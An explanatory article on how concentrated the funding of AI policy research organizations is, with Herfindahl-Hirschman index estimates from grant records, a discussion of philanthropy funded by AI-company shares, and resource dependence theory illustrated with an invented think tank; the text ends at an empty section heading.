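# Funder concentration and credibility in AI policy research organizations

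## AI policy research organizations and who pays for them

AI policy research organizations study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence, and they try to inform the people who make those decisions. Most are nonprofits. Their staff write reports, brief officials in private, testify before legislatures, comment on draft rules and train people who later take government jobs. Hardly any of these organizations could support themselves by selling their work to readers, so they rely on money from foundations, government agencies, technology companies or rich individuals. These funders often have firm views about AI.

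Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's or an organization's money comes from a few sources. A large share of the philanthropic money in AI policy comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Some think tanks also take gifts from the companies whose products they write about. Officials rely on these organizations for expertise that their own offices lack, so it matters how funding affects their advice.

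### What the organizations do

RAND, a large contract research organization, began in 1946 as a project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. Outside clients commission most of its studies, and RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Researchers at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology study how to secure advanced AI systems, how much computing power and electricity these systems need, and how people might misuse them in biology. However, RAND says that the center's researchers initiate much of this work themselves and that donors fund it.

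The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in early 2019. It works on questions from policymakers and topics its staff propose. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, the center does not lobby or advocate for policies, though its authors may assess which actions would promote security. However, judging that one option serves security better than another comes close to recommending it.

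A specialist institute such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, works only on AI. Its 2025 papers included a forecast of how many AI models will cross the computing thresholds that regulators use, and an estimate of how far AI could raise the risk of a biological attack by one person. With 40 full-time staff, it can also shape the field through its staff's outside work and its fellowships. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director of policy and research served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, other staff went on secondment to a British ministry and to the OECD, and its researchers commented on the safety policies of AI companies. It also accepted more than 70 people for three-month fellowships, out of some 18,000 applications. About 60 percent of its former fellows hold a longer-term job in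 AI governance a year after they finish.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, mainly places people with technical backgrounds in policy jobs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes how the program works. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, then talk to possible hosts, including Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full time for one or two years, at a base salary of $105,000 for most fellows in 2023. Fellow and host decide what the fellow works on. The argument for the program is that government cannot hire such people quickly or pay them well. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a donor adviser's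 assessment, puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government below 1 percent and counts more than 50 Horizon placements. Horizon's early reliance on funding from Coefficient Giving set off a public dispute in 2023.

Companies are prominent among the funders of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank founded in 2006. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as drug makers, telecom companies and a few family foundations.

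### The kinds of money

Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and AI policy work, looks for promising organizations, investigates them and recommends grants, which the foundation's staff would otherwise do. The couple co-founded it, and Tuna chairs it. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It changed its name partly to signal that it now works with many donors, and it has turned its programs into funds that others can join. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the more than $300 million outsiders had given on its advice by the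 time of the name change went mostly to global health. The couple's fortune is probably still the main source of its AI policy funding.

With government contracts, unlike grants, the client usually orders a particular piece of work. RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $469.7 million. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent of it, according to figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*, and private companies supplied less than 1 percent. It is debatable whether the federal share counts as dependence on one funder. The Army and the Department of Health and Human Services buy different studies and have separate budgets, but one administration or one Congress can cut both budgets.

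Corporate money comes as gifts or as fees. Google's *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* announced $15 million from the company's charitable arm, Google.org, for think tanks and academic institutions, adding to a program the company began in 2023. Fees are more common at organizations with a technical skill to sell. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on trends in AI, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the British government. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organization seeks prices at least as high as an industry consultant's, so that donors do not subsidize the client, and full editorial control over anything publishable. Epoch AI also keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a financial stake in its subject independent of its funders.

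Individual donors range from people who give small sums online to a few who give as much as a foundation. Under US tax law, donors to charities, or 501(c)(3) organizations, may deduct their gifts, but the charities may lobby only to a limited extent. Groups organized under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without that limit, but their donors get no deduction.

The terms of a gift matter about as much as its size. A restricted grant must be spent on a stated purpose, such as the $2.74 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers. A general-support grant lets the recipient decide how to spend it. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records one of $2.8 million. RAND has received both kinds. Its contributions came to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, and $71.9 million of that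 carried donor restrictions, although some restrictions only fix the year in which RAND may spend the money. By contrast, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend a $6 million gift as he saw fit. He put it into RAND's technology and security policy center, according to Coefficient Giving's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*.

Researchers usually prefer general support. In a CSET statement on a grant that took the center's funding past $100 million over five years, Dewey Murdick, its director at the time, praised flexible funding for letting his staff pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". General support does have that advantage, but it does not remove the funder's influence. If one flexible grant covers most of the payroll, every job depends on its renewal, and the staff know roughly what the funder cares about.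 A restricted grant gives the funder more say over one project and possibly less over everything else.

Money also passes through intermediaries, a practice called regranting. A donor may give money to an organization that picks the recipients, or may use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Public records then tend to name the intermediary as the giver, although the ultimate donor, the person or company the money started with, is the one that matters for questions of influence. RAND's list of donors includes the entry "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)", but lists the same trust again, under gifts for particular purposes, with no adviser. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of grants from tax filings, shows Horizon receiving $6.45 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community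 Foundation for "Education", and neither the label nor the foundation's name identifies the ultimate donor.

### What dependence can do

The Larch Institute, an invented AI policy research organization, has six researchers and spends $1 million a year. A foundation gives it $700,000 in general support, a government agency pays $150,000 for a study, a chip maker gives $100,000, and individuals give the remaining $50,000.

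Larch depends on the foundation, and the foundation's 70 percent share of its funding is only part of the reason. The director could risk annoying the foundation if three others would gladly take over, but if none would, she would be careful even if its share were 40 percent.

Concentration across a field differs from one institute's dependence on a funder. Suppose there are ten institutes of Larch's size and each gets 70 percent of its money from a different foundation. Each depends on one foundation, yet no foundation supplies more than 7 percent of the field's money. Suppose instead that one foundation provides 40 percent of each institute's budget, and the institutes raise the rest from separate sources. No institute has a majority funder, but if that foundation stopped funding the field, all ten would lose money in the same year. Economists measure this kind of concentration with the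 Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

An agenda effect is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study and which organizations survive. Suppose the foundation's officers worry about AI and engineered pathogens. Larch's staff want to write about that and about AI in hospital staffing, but they find money only for the pathogen study and drop the other. A neighboring institute that studies discrimination by hiring software loses its grant and closes. These funding decisions have changed what policymakers can read, even if every sentence Larch publishes is correct and the foundation never asked to see a draft.

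Sponsorship bias is the tendency of funded work to reach findings that suit the funder. The chip maker's gift pays for a Larch paper on export limits. The result depends on how fast foreign rivals would fill the gap. Published estimates include a high figure and a low one, both defensible. Larch's researchers use the high one and conclude that the limits hurt domestic firms. They have not lied, and they may not have noticed that their choice favored the funder.

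Funders can choose people who already agree with them, so it is easy to mistake agreement for sponsorship bias. If Larch's director had argued against export limits for ten years before the chip maker approached her, the gift helped her spread her view without changing it. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) examines the contributions of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to American innovation and concludes that their efforts "should be praised rather than excoriated". ITIF lists all five companies as supporters. That is a good reason to read the report with care, but it is weak evidence that the money produced the conclusion. ITIF's stated mission is to promote innovation, and a think tank with that mission might well have reached the same conclusion without the companies' money. It is hard to tell from one case whether funding changed a conclusion, so one needs many studies of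 the same question, some sponsored and some not.

Perceived independence is how free of its funders' influence an organization seems to its audience, which can differ from how free it is. Suppose Larch's agreement with the foundation bars the foundation from any say over publications, and Larch has twice published papers against bills the foundation liked. A congressional aide who knows only that the foundation provides 70 percent of Larch's funding may still discount its next report. Suppose instead that Larch lists forty donors alphabetically without amounts, to look broadly funded, while an executive at one company suggests its topics and comments on its drafts. The aide would trust Larch more in this second case, despite having less reason to.

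AI policy research organizations have some choice in how much they disclose about their funders. Epoch AI publishes the dates of its grants and the dollar amounts of nearly all of them. CSET groups its donors into bands by amount, and Coefficient Giving is the only donor in the top band, for $10 million and more. RAND names everyone who gave more than $100,000 but gives totals only by category. On ITIF's list, a company that gave $11,000 looks the same as one that gave $1 million. The organizations that disclose the most also make it easiest for critics to attack their dependence on funders.

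Written policies offer only limited protection against donor influence. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon had "a really hands-off relationship" with Coefficient Giving and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policy outcomes. An older, undated version of GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy ruled out donations from for-profit organizations, while acknowledging that most of GovAI's funding had come from Coefficient Giving. Such rules can stop a donor from dictating a finding, but they can do little about an agenda effect, which can occur without any instructions. They also don't cover non-financial ties, such as the interim head of CSET, Helen Toner, sitting on GovAI's board.

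AI policy research depends on a few funders, which raises three questions. The first is what gets studied, and which subjects are neglected because no large funder cares about them. The second is whom officials and the public believe once they know who paid, and whether they discount the right people. The third is how widely the views of government advisers vary if many of them owe their jobs to the same few donors.

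## Grant records: how concentrated the funding is

No public register lists every gift to AI policy organizations, so researchers have to estimate concentration from what funders and grantees disclose. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (last updated November 1, 2026) compiles thirteen funders' giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. Manifund, which runs a platform where donors fund public project proposals, is one of the thirteen. The bulletin covers AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and much of that money pays for technical research rather than policy work. Several of the amounts are guesses based on public information.

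### The index for 2025 and 2026

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, needs only each funder's share of the total. If funder i gives aᵢ dollars out of a total of A, its share is sᵢ = aᵢ / A, and

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is 1 for an organization with a single funder and 0.1 (10 × 0.1²) for one with ten equal funders. Because the HHI squares each funder's share, one large share raises it far more than many small ones do.

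| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | no figure | 100 |
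| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
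| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |

The 2025 amounts total $566.2 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 72.2 percent, which contributes 0.522 to the HHI, the sum of the funders' squared shares. Longview adds 0.011 and the other six funders together add 0.008, for an HHI of 0.541. The 2026 amounts total $1,852 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 54.0 percent, which contributes 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the other ten funders together 0.008, for an HHI of 0.330. Funding split equally among 1.8 funders in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026 would be equally concentrated (1 divided by the HHI).

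Most of that apparent fall comes from funders whose 2025 entries are blank or zero. Manifund gives no 2025 figure for Astralis or GTR and lists zero for the OpenAI Foundation, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot. Among the eight funders with amounts in both years, Coefficient Giving's share falls only from 72 to 70 percent and the HHI from 0.54 to 0.51. Lightcone Commons started in 2026, so its zero is correct, but Astralis may have spent money in 2025, since it reported deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it had spent $30 million that year, Coefficient Giving's 2025 share would have been 69 percent and the HHI 0.49.

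The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain number in the table. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its name for protection against AI's risks, and Manifund extrapolated the $250 million from that statement. By November the foundation had still not published a list of those grants.

Coefficient Giving's own row is uncertain too. Manifund got $409 million by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, but those lists are incomplete and omit, for example, a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work: $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August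 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. With $351 million in place of $409 million, the HHI for 2025 would be 0.50. The 2025 index is therefore around 0.5, and the data are too uncertain to justify a third decimal place.

### Counting by ultimate donor

Good Ventures gives through Coefficient Giving, so the two already count as one funder. But Moskovitz also gives through funders in other rows of the table. In 2026 he joined Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the second funder of SFF's main round. He pays $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the round, or 46 percent. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders included him at about $5 million.

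The couple's total is $1,034 million, or 55.8 percent of the 2026 total, if those sums are combined on one line and everything Coefficient Giving disburses is counted as their money. Tallinn's total, including the $10 million he offered Lightcone Commons, is about $45 million. The HHI rises from 0.33 to 0.35. The correction is small because SFF and Lightcone Commons are small next to Coefficient Giving. It is also slightly too large, since some of what Coefficient Giving disburses comes from other donors.

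Two further corrections would barely change the measured concentration. BlueDot makes grants but also receives them from Coefficient Giving, so the table counts some dollars twice. Removing BlueDot's row would raise the couple's share by less than half a percentage point. Longview mostly recommends grants for unnamed donors to make, so counting it as one funder overstates concentration. If its $200 million came from ten equal donors, the HHI would fall by 0.01.

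The ultimate donor may not always be the right unit for measuring concentration. Twelve part-time recommenders evaluate applications to SFF, while 43 grant staff work on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turned down can therefore get Moskovitz's money from people who judge differently. This helps against an agenda effect that arises from one team's taste in topics, but both sources would still end if the couple lost interest in the field or lost their fortune.

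### Where the field begins and ends

The thirteen rows leave out most company money, all government contracts and older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Manifund mentions some of the omissions. NVIDIA, for instance, has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, and has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labor market.

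Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 money drops below half if one counts a year of NVIDIA's computing power and the full sums from Mercor and Anthropic.

| Way of counting the 2026 money | Largest source's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen funders as listed | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| By ultimate donor | 55.8% | 0.35 |
| Without the OpenAI Foundation | 62.4% | 0.42 |
| Only the eight funders with 2025 amounts | 69.6% | 0.51 |
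| With NVIDIA, Mercor and Anthropic added | 46.6% | 0.26 |

Including government money could lower Coefficient Giving's share of funding further. Federal agencies paid RAND roughly $333 million in fiscal 2025, but most of that was for work on subjects other than AI policy. Counting all of it as AI policy funding would greatly understate Coefficient Giving's importance to people who study AI.

Manifund's table may also miss many philanthropic donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), a post inviting other donors into the field, estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Manifund's table totals only $566 million for 2025, although Coefficient Giving and Longview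 each more than doubled their giving from 2024 to 2025. Either the 2024 estimate includes donors that the table lacks or one of the totals is wrong. The first explanation is plausible because Trace, Manifund's separate database of AI safety grants, lists more than 800 funders.

None of these totals separates out policy work. If $300 million of the 2026 money went to policy, Coefficient Giving could have provided $100 million or $200 million of it without changing any figure in the table. Some of the smaller funders lean toward policy. Governance is Macroscopic's only named AI program, Astralis pays for governance work in Europe and Asia, and Tallinn wants to fund efforts to restrict AI through liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. This suggests that Coefficient Giving provides a somewhat smaller share of policy funding than of technical research funding, though that is a guess based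 on the funders' stated aims.

A fieldwide index also hides funding losses in small sub-causes. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the foundation announced that it would stop funding several sub-causes that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. A cut of that size barely changes the HHI of a whole field, but an organization in one of those sub-causes could lose most of its budget.

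### Single organizations

For a single organization, the useful figure is the largest funder's share of its revenue, which requires both the grant amount and the organization's total revenue. Grant amounts are easier to find. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a compilation from tax filings, shows that the foundation gave Georgetown University $17.89 million for CSET, Horizon $11.84 million and RAND $10.50 million in one year. GrantExec labels the year 2024, but the foundation's total assets of $5.86 billion match the filing for the year to June 2023 in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The three grants made up 13 percent of the foundation's giving to all causes that year, and the CSET grant was its largest.

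Good Ventures' grant to RAND equals about 2 percent of RAND's total revenue in fiscal 2025, or about 11 percent of its contributions, which exclude contract work. These figures are rough because the grant and the revenue cover different years. The share would be much higher for the part of RAND that works on AI, which depends on donors far more than the rest does, so the 2 percent figure is very weak evidence about the independence of a RAND report on AI.

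Funding concentration is easier to measure at BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety and policy. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, including $25.6 million from a three-year grant made in 2025 by Coefficient Giving, its largest funder. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore at least 36 percent, and probably more, because it has since transferred one of its grant programs to BlueDot, along with money to run it.

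Epoch AI is an example of how a funder's share can grow without any intention to dominate. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. This raises its average annual support from less than $8.5 million to about $23 million. Epoch AI is using the money to roughly triple its capacity. Unless Epoch AI's other income grows about as fast, Coefficient Giving will fund a larger share of its budget.

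FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that is adding a technical governance team. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) links a diverse funding base to "maintaining independence and research integrity" and names five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET, and a safety fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. FAR.AI doesn't publish how much each gave, so one of them could have given most of the money. The five also aren't fully separate, since Coefficient Giving is CSET's largest donor.

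The same gap in disclosure makes it impossible to measure how much organizations funded mainly by companies depend on any one donor. ITIF lists its donors without amounts, so the largest might provide 5 percent of its revenue or 40 percent. In the published figures, dependence on Coefficient Giving looks like the field's only problem partly because Coefficient Giving publishes its grants.

### Money from AI company shares

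A much larger source of funding may soon change all of these figures. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimates that AI companies' rising value has created about $370 billion in philanthropic capital. This includes the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion in May 2026, pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and employees' pledges. If the holders paid out 10 percent a year, they would give about $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounds this to "$40-ish billion" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and adds that it would be less than a tenth of US giving.

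The projection assumed that both companies would list on the stock market. Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and Canelakes breaks down what its charitable commitments were worth at the end of the third day of trading:

- The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the total, into its Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion.
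- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company will match them with some $53 billion more, both at $95 a share. At the lower closing price, these pledges and the fund came to about $144 billion.
- The co-founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offering price, come on top. Anthropic's stock market filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force.

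Little of this can be paid out soon. Most holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days, and the co-founders can't for up to a year, unless financial results trigger an earlier release. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for payouts. Employees can place shares in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

The 10 percent payout rate is more doubtful than the share values. The OpenAI Foundation planned to commit at least $1 billion over about a year, less than half a percent of its $220 billion. Good Ventures disbursed $377 million in the year to June 2024, just under 5 percent of its assets. If the new donors gave at either rate, annual giving would be well below $37 billion, at least at first.

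Most of the money will also go to other causes, such as health and poverty. If 5 percent of the $37 billion reached AI safety and policy, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Going by the proportions in Ransohoff's figures, about $1.1 billion would come from the OpenAI Foundation and $750 million from Anthropic's founders and staff. Adding these amounts to the 2026 table, with the $1.1 billion replacing the OpenAI Foundation's present $250 million, brings the total to about $3.45 billion. The HHI then depends on what one counts as a single source.

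| What counts as one source | Largest source | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor | OpenAI Foundation | 32% | 0.19 |
| Each company whose shares pay for the gifts | OpenAI Foundation | 32% | 0.24 |
| Each adviser, if all Anthropic donors followed Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving | 51% | 0.36 |
| All AI company shares together | AI company shares | 54% | 0.38 |

The wave would make the field less concentrated by the usual count but more concentrated by the last count, with over half the money coming from shares in two companies that the grantees study. The last count makes sense for a shock that hits both companies at once. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so that a fall in share prices would cut the budget for scrutiny just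 when the case for it was strongest. The risk is real, but the argument goes too far, because donors can sell shares and hold the proceeds in other assets once their lockups end, as the donors behind Good Ventures could with their Facebook shares. Still, the sums can change quickly. Charitable commitments of Anthropic stock lost about $12 billion of their value between the first day of trading and the third.

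The last count is also relevant to the worry that donors share an outlook, which remains after they sell their stock. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have distinctive views about the world's future, and suggests that these may shape AI philanthropy more than Ransohoff allows. A thousand Anthropic employees with separate accounts count as a thousand donors, but they have worked at the same company and have much of their wealth in its stock.

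The row for advisers is an extreme case. Smith says Coefficient Giving is a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger told him that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Berger as saying in a public discussion, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role."

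Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, have their own connection to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor and a nonvoting observer on its board. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would now be worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

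The nonprofit might be Good Ventures, but the tax data on ProPublica don't show whether it is. The latest filing there covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and the summary gives total assets of $7.94 billion without naming any holdings. The filing for the year to June 2025 is the first that could show Good Ventures receiving the shares. Until the couple or a filing identifies the nonprofit, outsiders can't know how many Anthropic shares it holds or whether they will fund AI policy grants.

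Giving up personal profit removes only one kind of conflict. If the shares pay for future grants, a rule that hurt Anthropic's share price would also shrink the grant budget. Moskovitz's public position doesn't suggest that this has swayed him. He told the Times that the couple invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

### Limits that funders and grantees set

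According to Coefficient Giving's October 2025 post, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source like Good Ventures. This creates what the post calls an implicit match, in which each dollar from another donor brings in about a dollar from Good Ventures.

If a grantee caps one funder's share of its budget at c, and everyone else gives a total of D, that funder can give at most c × D / (1 − c). This equals D at a cap of one half and half of D at a cap of one third. The Larch Institute, an invented example, gets $700,000 of its $1 million budget from one foundation and the rest from others. If its director immediately imposed a cap of one half, the foundation could give only $300,000 and the budget would drop to $600,000. To keep the budget at $1 million, she would first have to raise $200,000 from new donors. A cap therefore reduces funding most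 at the organizations that most need one, and a young organization may have no other donors to turn to.

Caps can also fail when they count funds instead of ultimate donors. Suppose Larch now gets 48 percent of its budget from Good Ventures and 10 percent from SFF's 2026 round, which meets its cap of one half. If 46 percent of the SFF money came from Moskovitz, the same share as in the whole round, then nearly 53 percent of Larch's budget comes from one fortune.

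Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. The October 2025 post gives several reasons for wanting more donors involved. Policy groups benefit from funders who fit their politics or region, such as identifiably right-of-center donors for a right-of-center group or European donors for a European one. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving would like it to make, including some to conservative groups. And other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. It admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already working in that area. It estimates that outside donors can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving has an interest in this estimate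 because it is recruiting donors to advise, but its reasoning is sound, since good projects that Good Ventures won't fund remain available to other donors.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies when it thinks their work serves its goals. In October 2026 it said its standard practice would now be to give any resulting shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, and to keep no financial interest. Manifund reports that the purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy funding independent of any stake in companies affected by that policy. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

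This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it removes the financial interest itself, but it leaves two gaps. It covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments from now on, so it leaves out the Anthropic stake that the couple moved in 2025. Coefficient Giving also already funds bed nets on a large scale, including through a $276 million grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo made with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If the donated shares rose, the malaria charity would need less from Coefficient Giving, which could then spend the savings elsewhere. Coefficient Giving would therefore still have an incentive, though a weak one compared with owning the shares.

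Astralis pools gifts from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", with no single donor dominating. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. The ban on employees' money goes further than GovAI's older rule against donations from for-profit organizations, and it would exclude Astralis from most of the giving that Anthropic's listing has made possible. Astralis has kept growing so far. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August and aimed for about $100 million by the end of the year.

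## Resource dependence theory and its tests on nonprofits

Resource dependence is an organization's reliance on outsiders who control something it needs and cannot easily get from others. It is a better guide to a funder's power over the organization than the funder's share of its budget. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built a theory around it to explain why large companies do things that make little sense if managers simply maximize profit, such as a car maker buying an iron mine. They argued that managers mostly try to keep the organization alive and protect their own freedom of action. Both aims depend on whoever controls what the organization needs, which for a nonprofit is mainly money.

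### What gives a funder power

Pfeffer and Salancik took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) summarizes the idea as A having power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. AcaWiki's summary of Pfeffer and Salancik's book, *The external control of organizations*, lists what makes B dependent: how important the resource is to B, how much discretion A has over who gets it, and how few others control it.

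The foundation's $700,000 a year is important to the invented Larch Institute, which could pay about two of its six researchers without it. If Larch had $350,000 in reserve, it could keep everyone for six months while it looked for a replacement. A small contribution can also be important if the work stops without it. The chip maker provides only 10 percent of Larch's budget, but if it also supplies the shipment data for Larch's research on export limits, it can end that research by withholding the data.

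The foundation also has wide discretion. Its officers can decline to renew the grant without giving a reason and award the money to someone else. The government agency that pays Larch $150,000 for a study has less freedom, because it must follow procurement rules and a losing bidder can file a protest.

The power this gives the foundation depends on Larch's alternatives. If three smaller funds would each give $100,000 to replace the foundation's grant, Larch depends on the foundation for the remaining $400,000. If a new donor with AI company shares offers to cover that $400,000, the foundation loses most of its power, even though it still supplies 70 percent of the budget.

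Dependence can be mutual. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed Fisher Body for car bodies while Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. A foundation with a lot of money to give and few capable institutes to fund needs those institutes. It also needs officials to trust them, since a report that officials ignore is worth little to the foundation. This gives the foundation a reason not to interfere with Larch's work. But Larch depends more on the foundation, because it would lose four jobs if they parted, while the foundation would lose only one grantee.

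According to Wry, Cobb and Aldrich's *More than a Metaphor* (2013), the book's most distinctive point is that an organization depends on several outsiders who want different things. Larch's chip maker would like looser export limits, and its foundation may want tighter ones. Larch can't please both, but it can keep some freedom by telling each that the other would object. With shares of 70 and 10 percent, however, Larch will usually disappoint the chip maker.

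### How organizations respond

Davis and Cobb summarize the book's advice to managers as choosing the least constraining arrangement that still secures the supply of resources.

If the foundation's officers want more work on engineered pathogens, Larch's director can comply by moving a researcher to that subject. She can also comply in name only. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, a set of university course notes by Jaquette, gives the example of a university that starts an outreach program to satisfy the state but gives it a tiny budget. Larch could announce a biosecurity program that consists of one part-time fellow, though this would stop working once an officer asked what the program had published.

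Diversifying is the most direct way to reduce dependence, but new donors have wishes of their own. According to a 2024 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the Mission Asset Fund, a nonprofit that serves many undocumented immigrants, passed up government money during the pandemic because it saw a potential conflict with that work. Larch might turn down a second AI company for a similar reason.

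Bringing the funder onto the board is riskier. Larch could offer a seat to the foundation's program officer, hoping he would come to feel responsible for Larch's survival. He would then have a vote on its budget and on whether the director keeps the job. Companies have grown wary of such appointments. Davis and Cobb report that by the 1990s few firms had major suppliers, buyers or bankers on their boards, partly because directors owe legal loyalty to the company they serve. A program officer on Larch's board would owe loyalty to Larch while helping the foundation decide whether to give it another grant.

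A company can use the same method to soften its critics. Jaquette's example is the College Board, which sells admissions tests and pays scholars of college access a generous stipend to sit on an advisory board. He says this makes them less critical, though he doesn't measure the effect. An AI company could do the same by appointing Larch's director to a paid safety council.

Pfeffer and Salancik treat a merger as the last resort. Larch can't buy the foundation that funds it, but it can merge with a rival institute that also gets 70 percent of its money from that foundation. The merged institute would still get 70 percent of its money from the foundation, but the foundation would find it harder to drop because it would no longer have a substitute for Larch.

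### Influence without instructions

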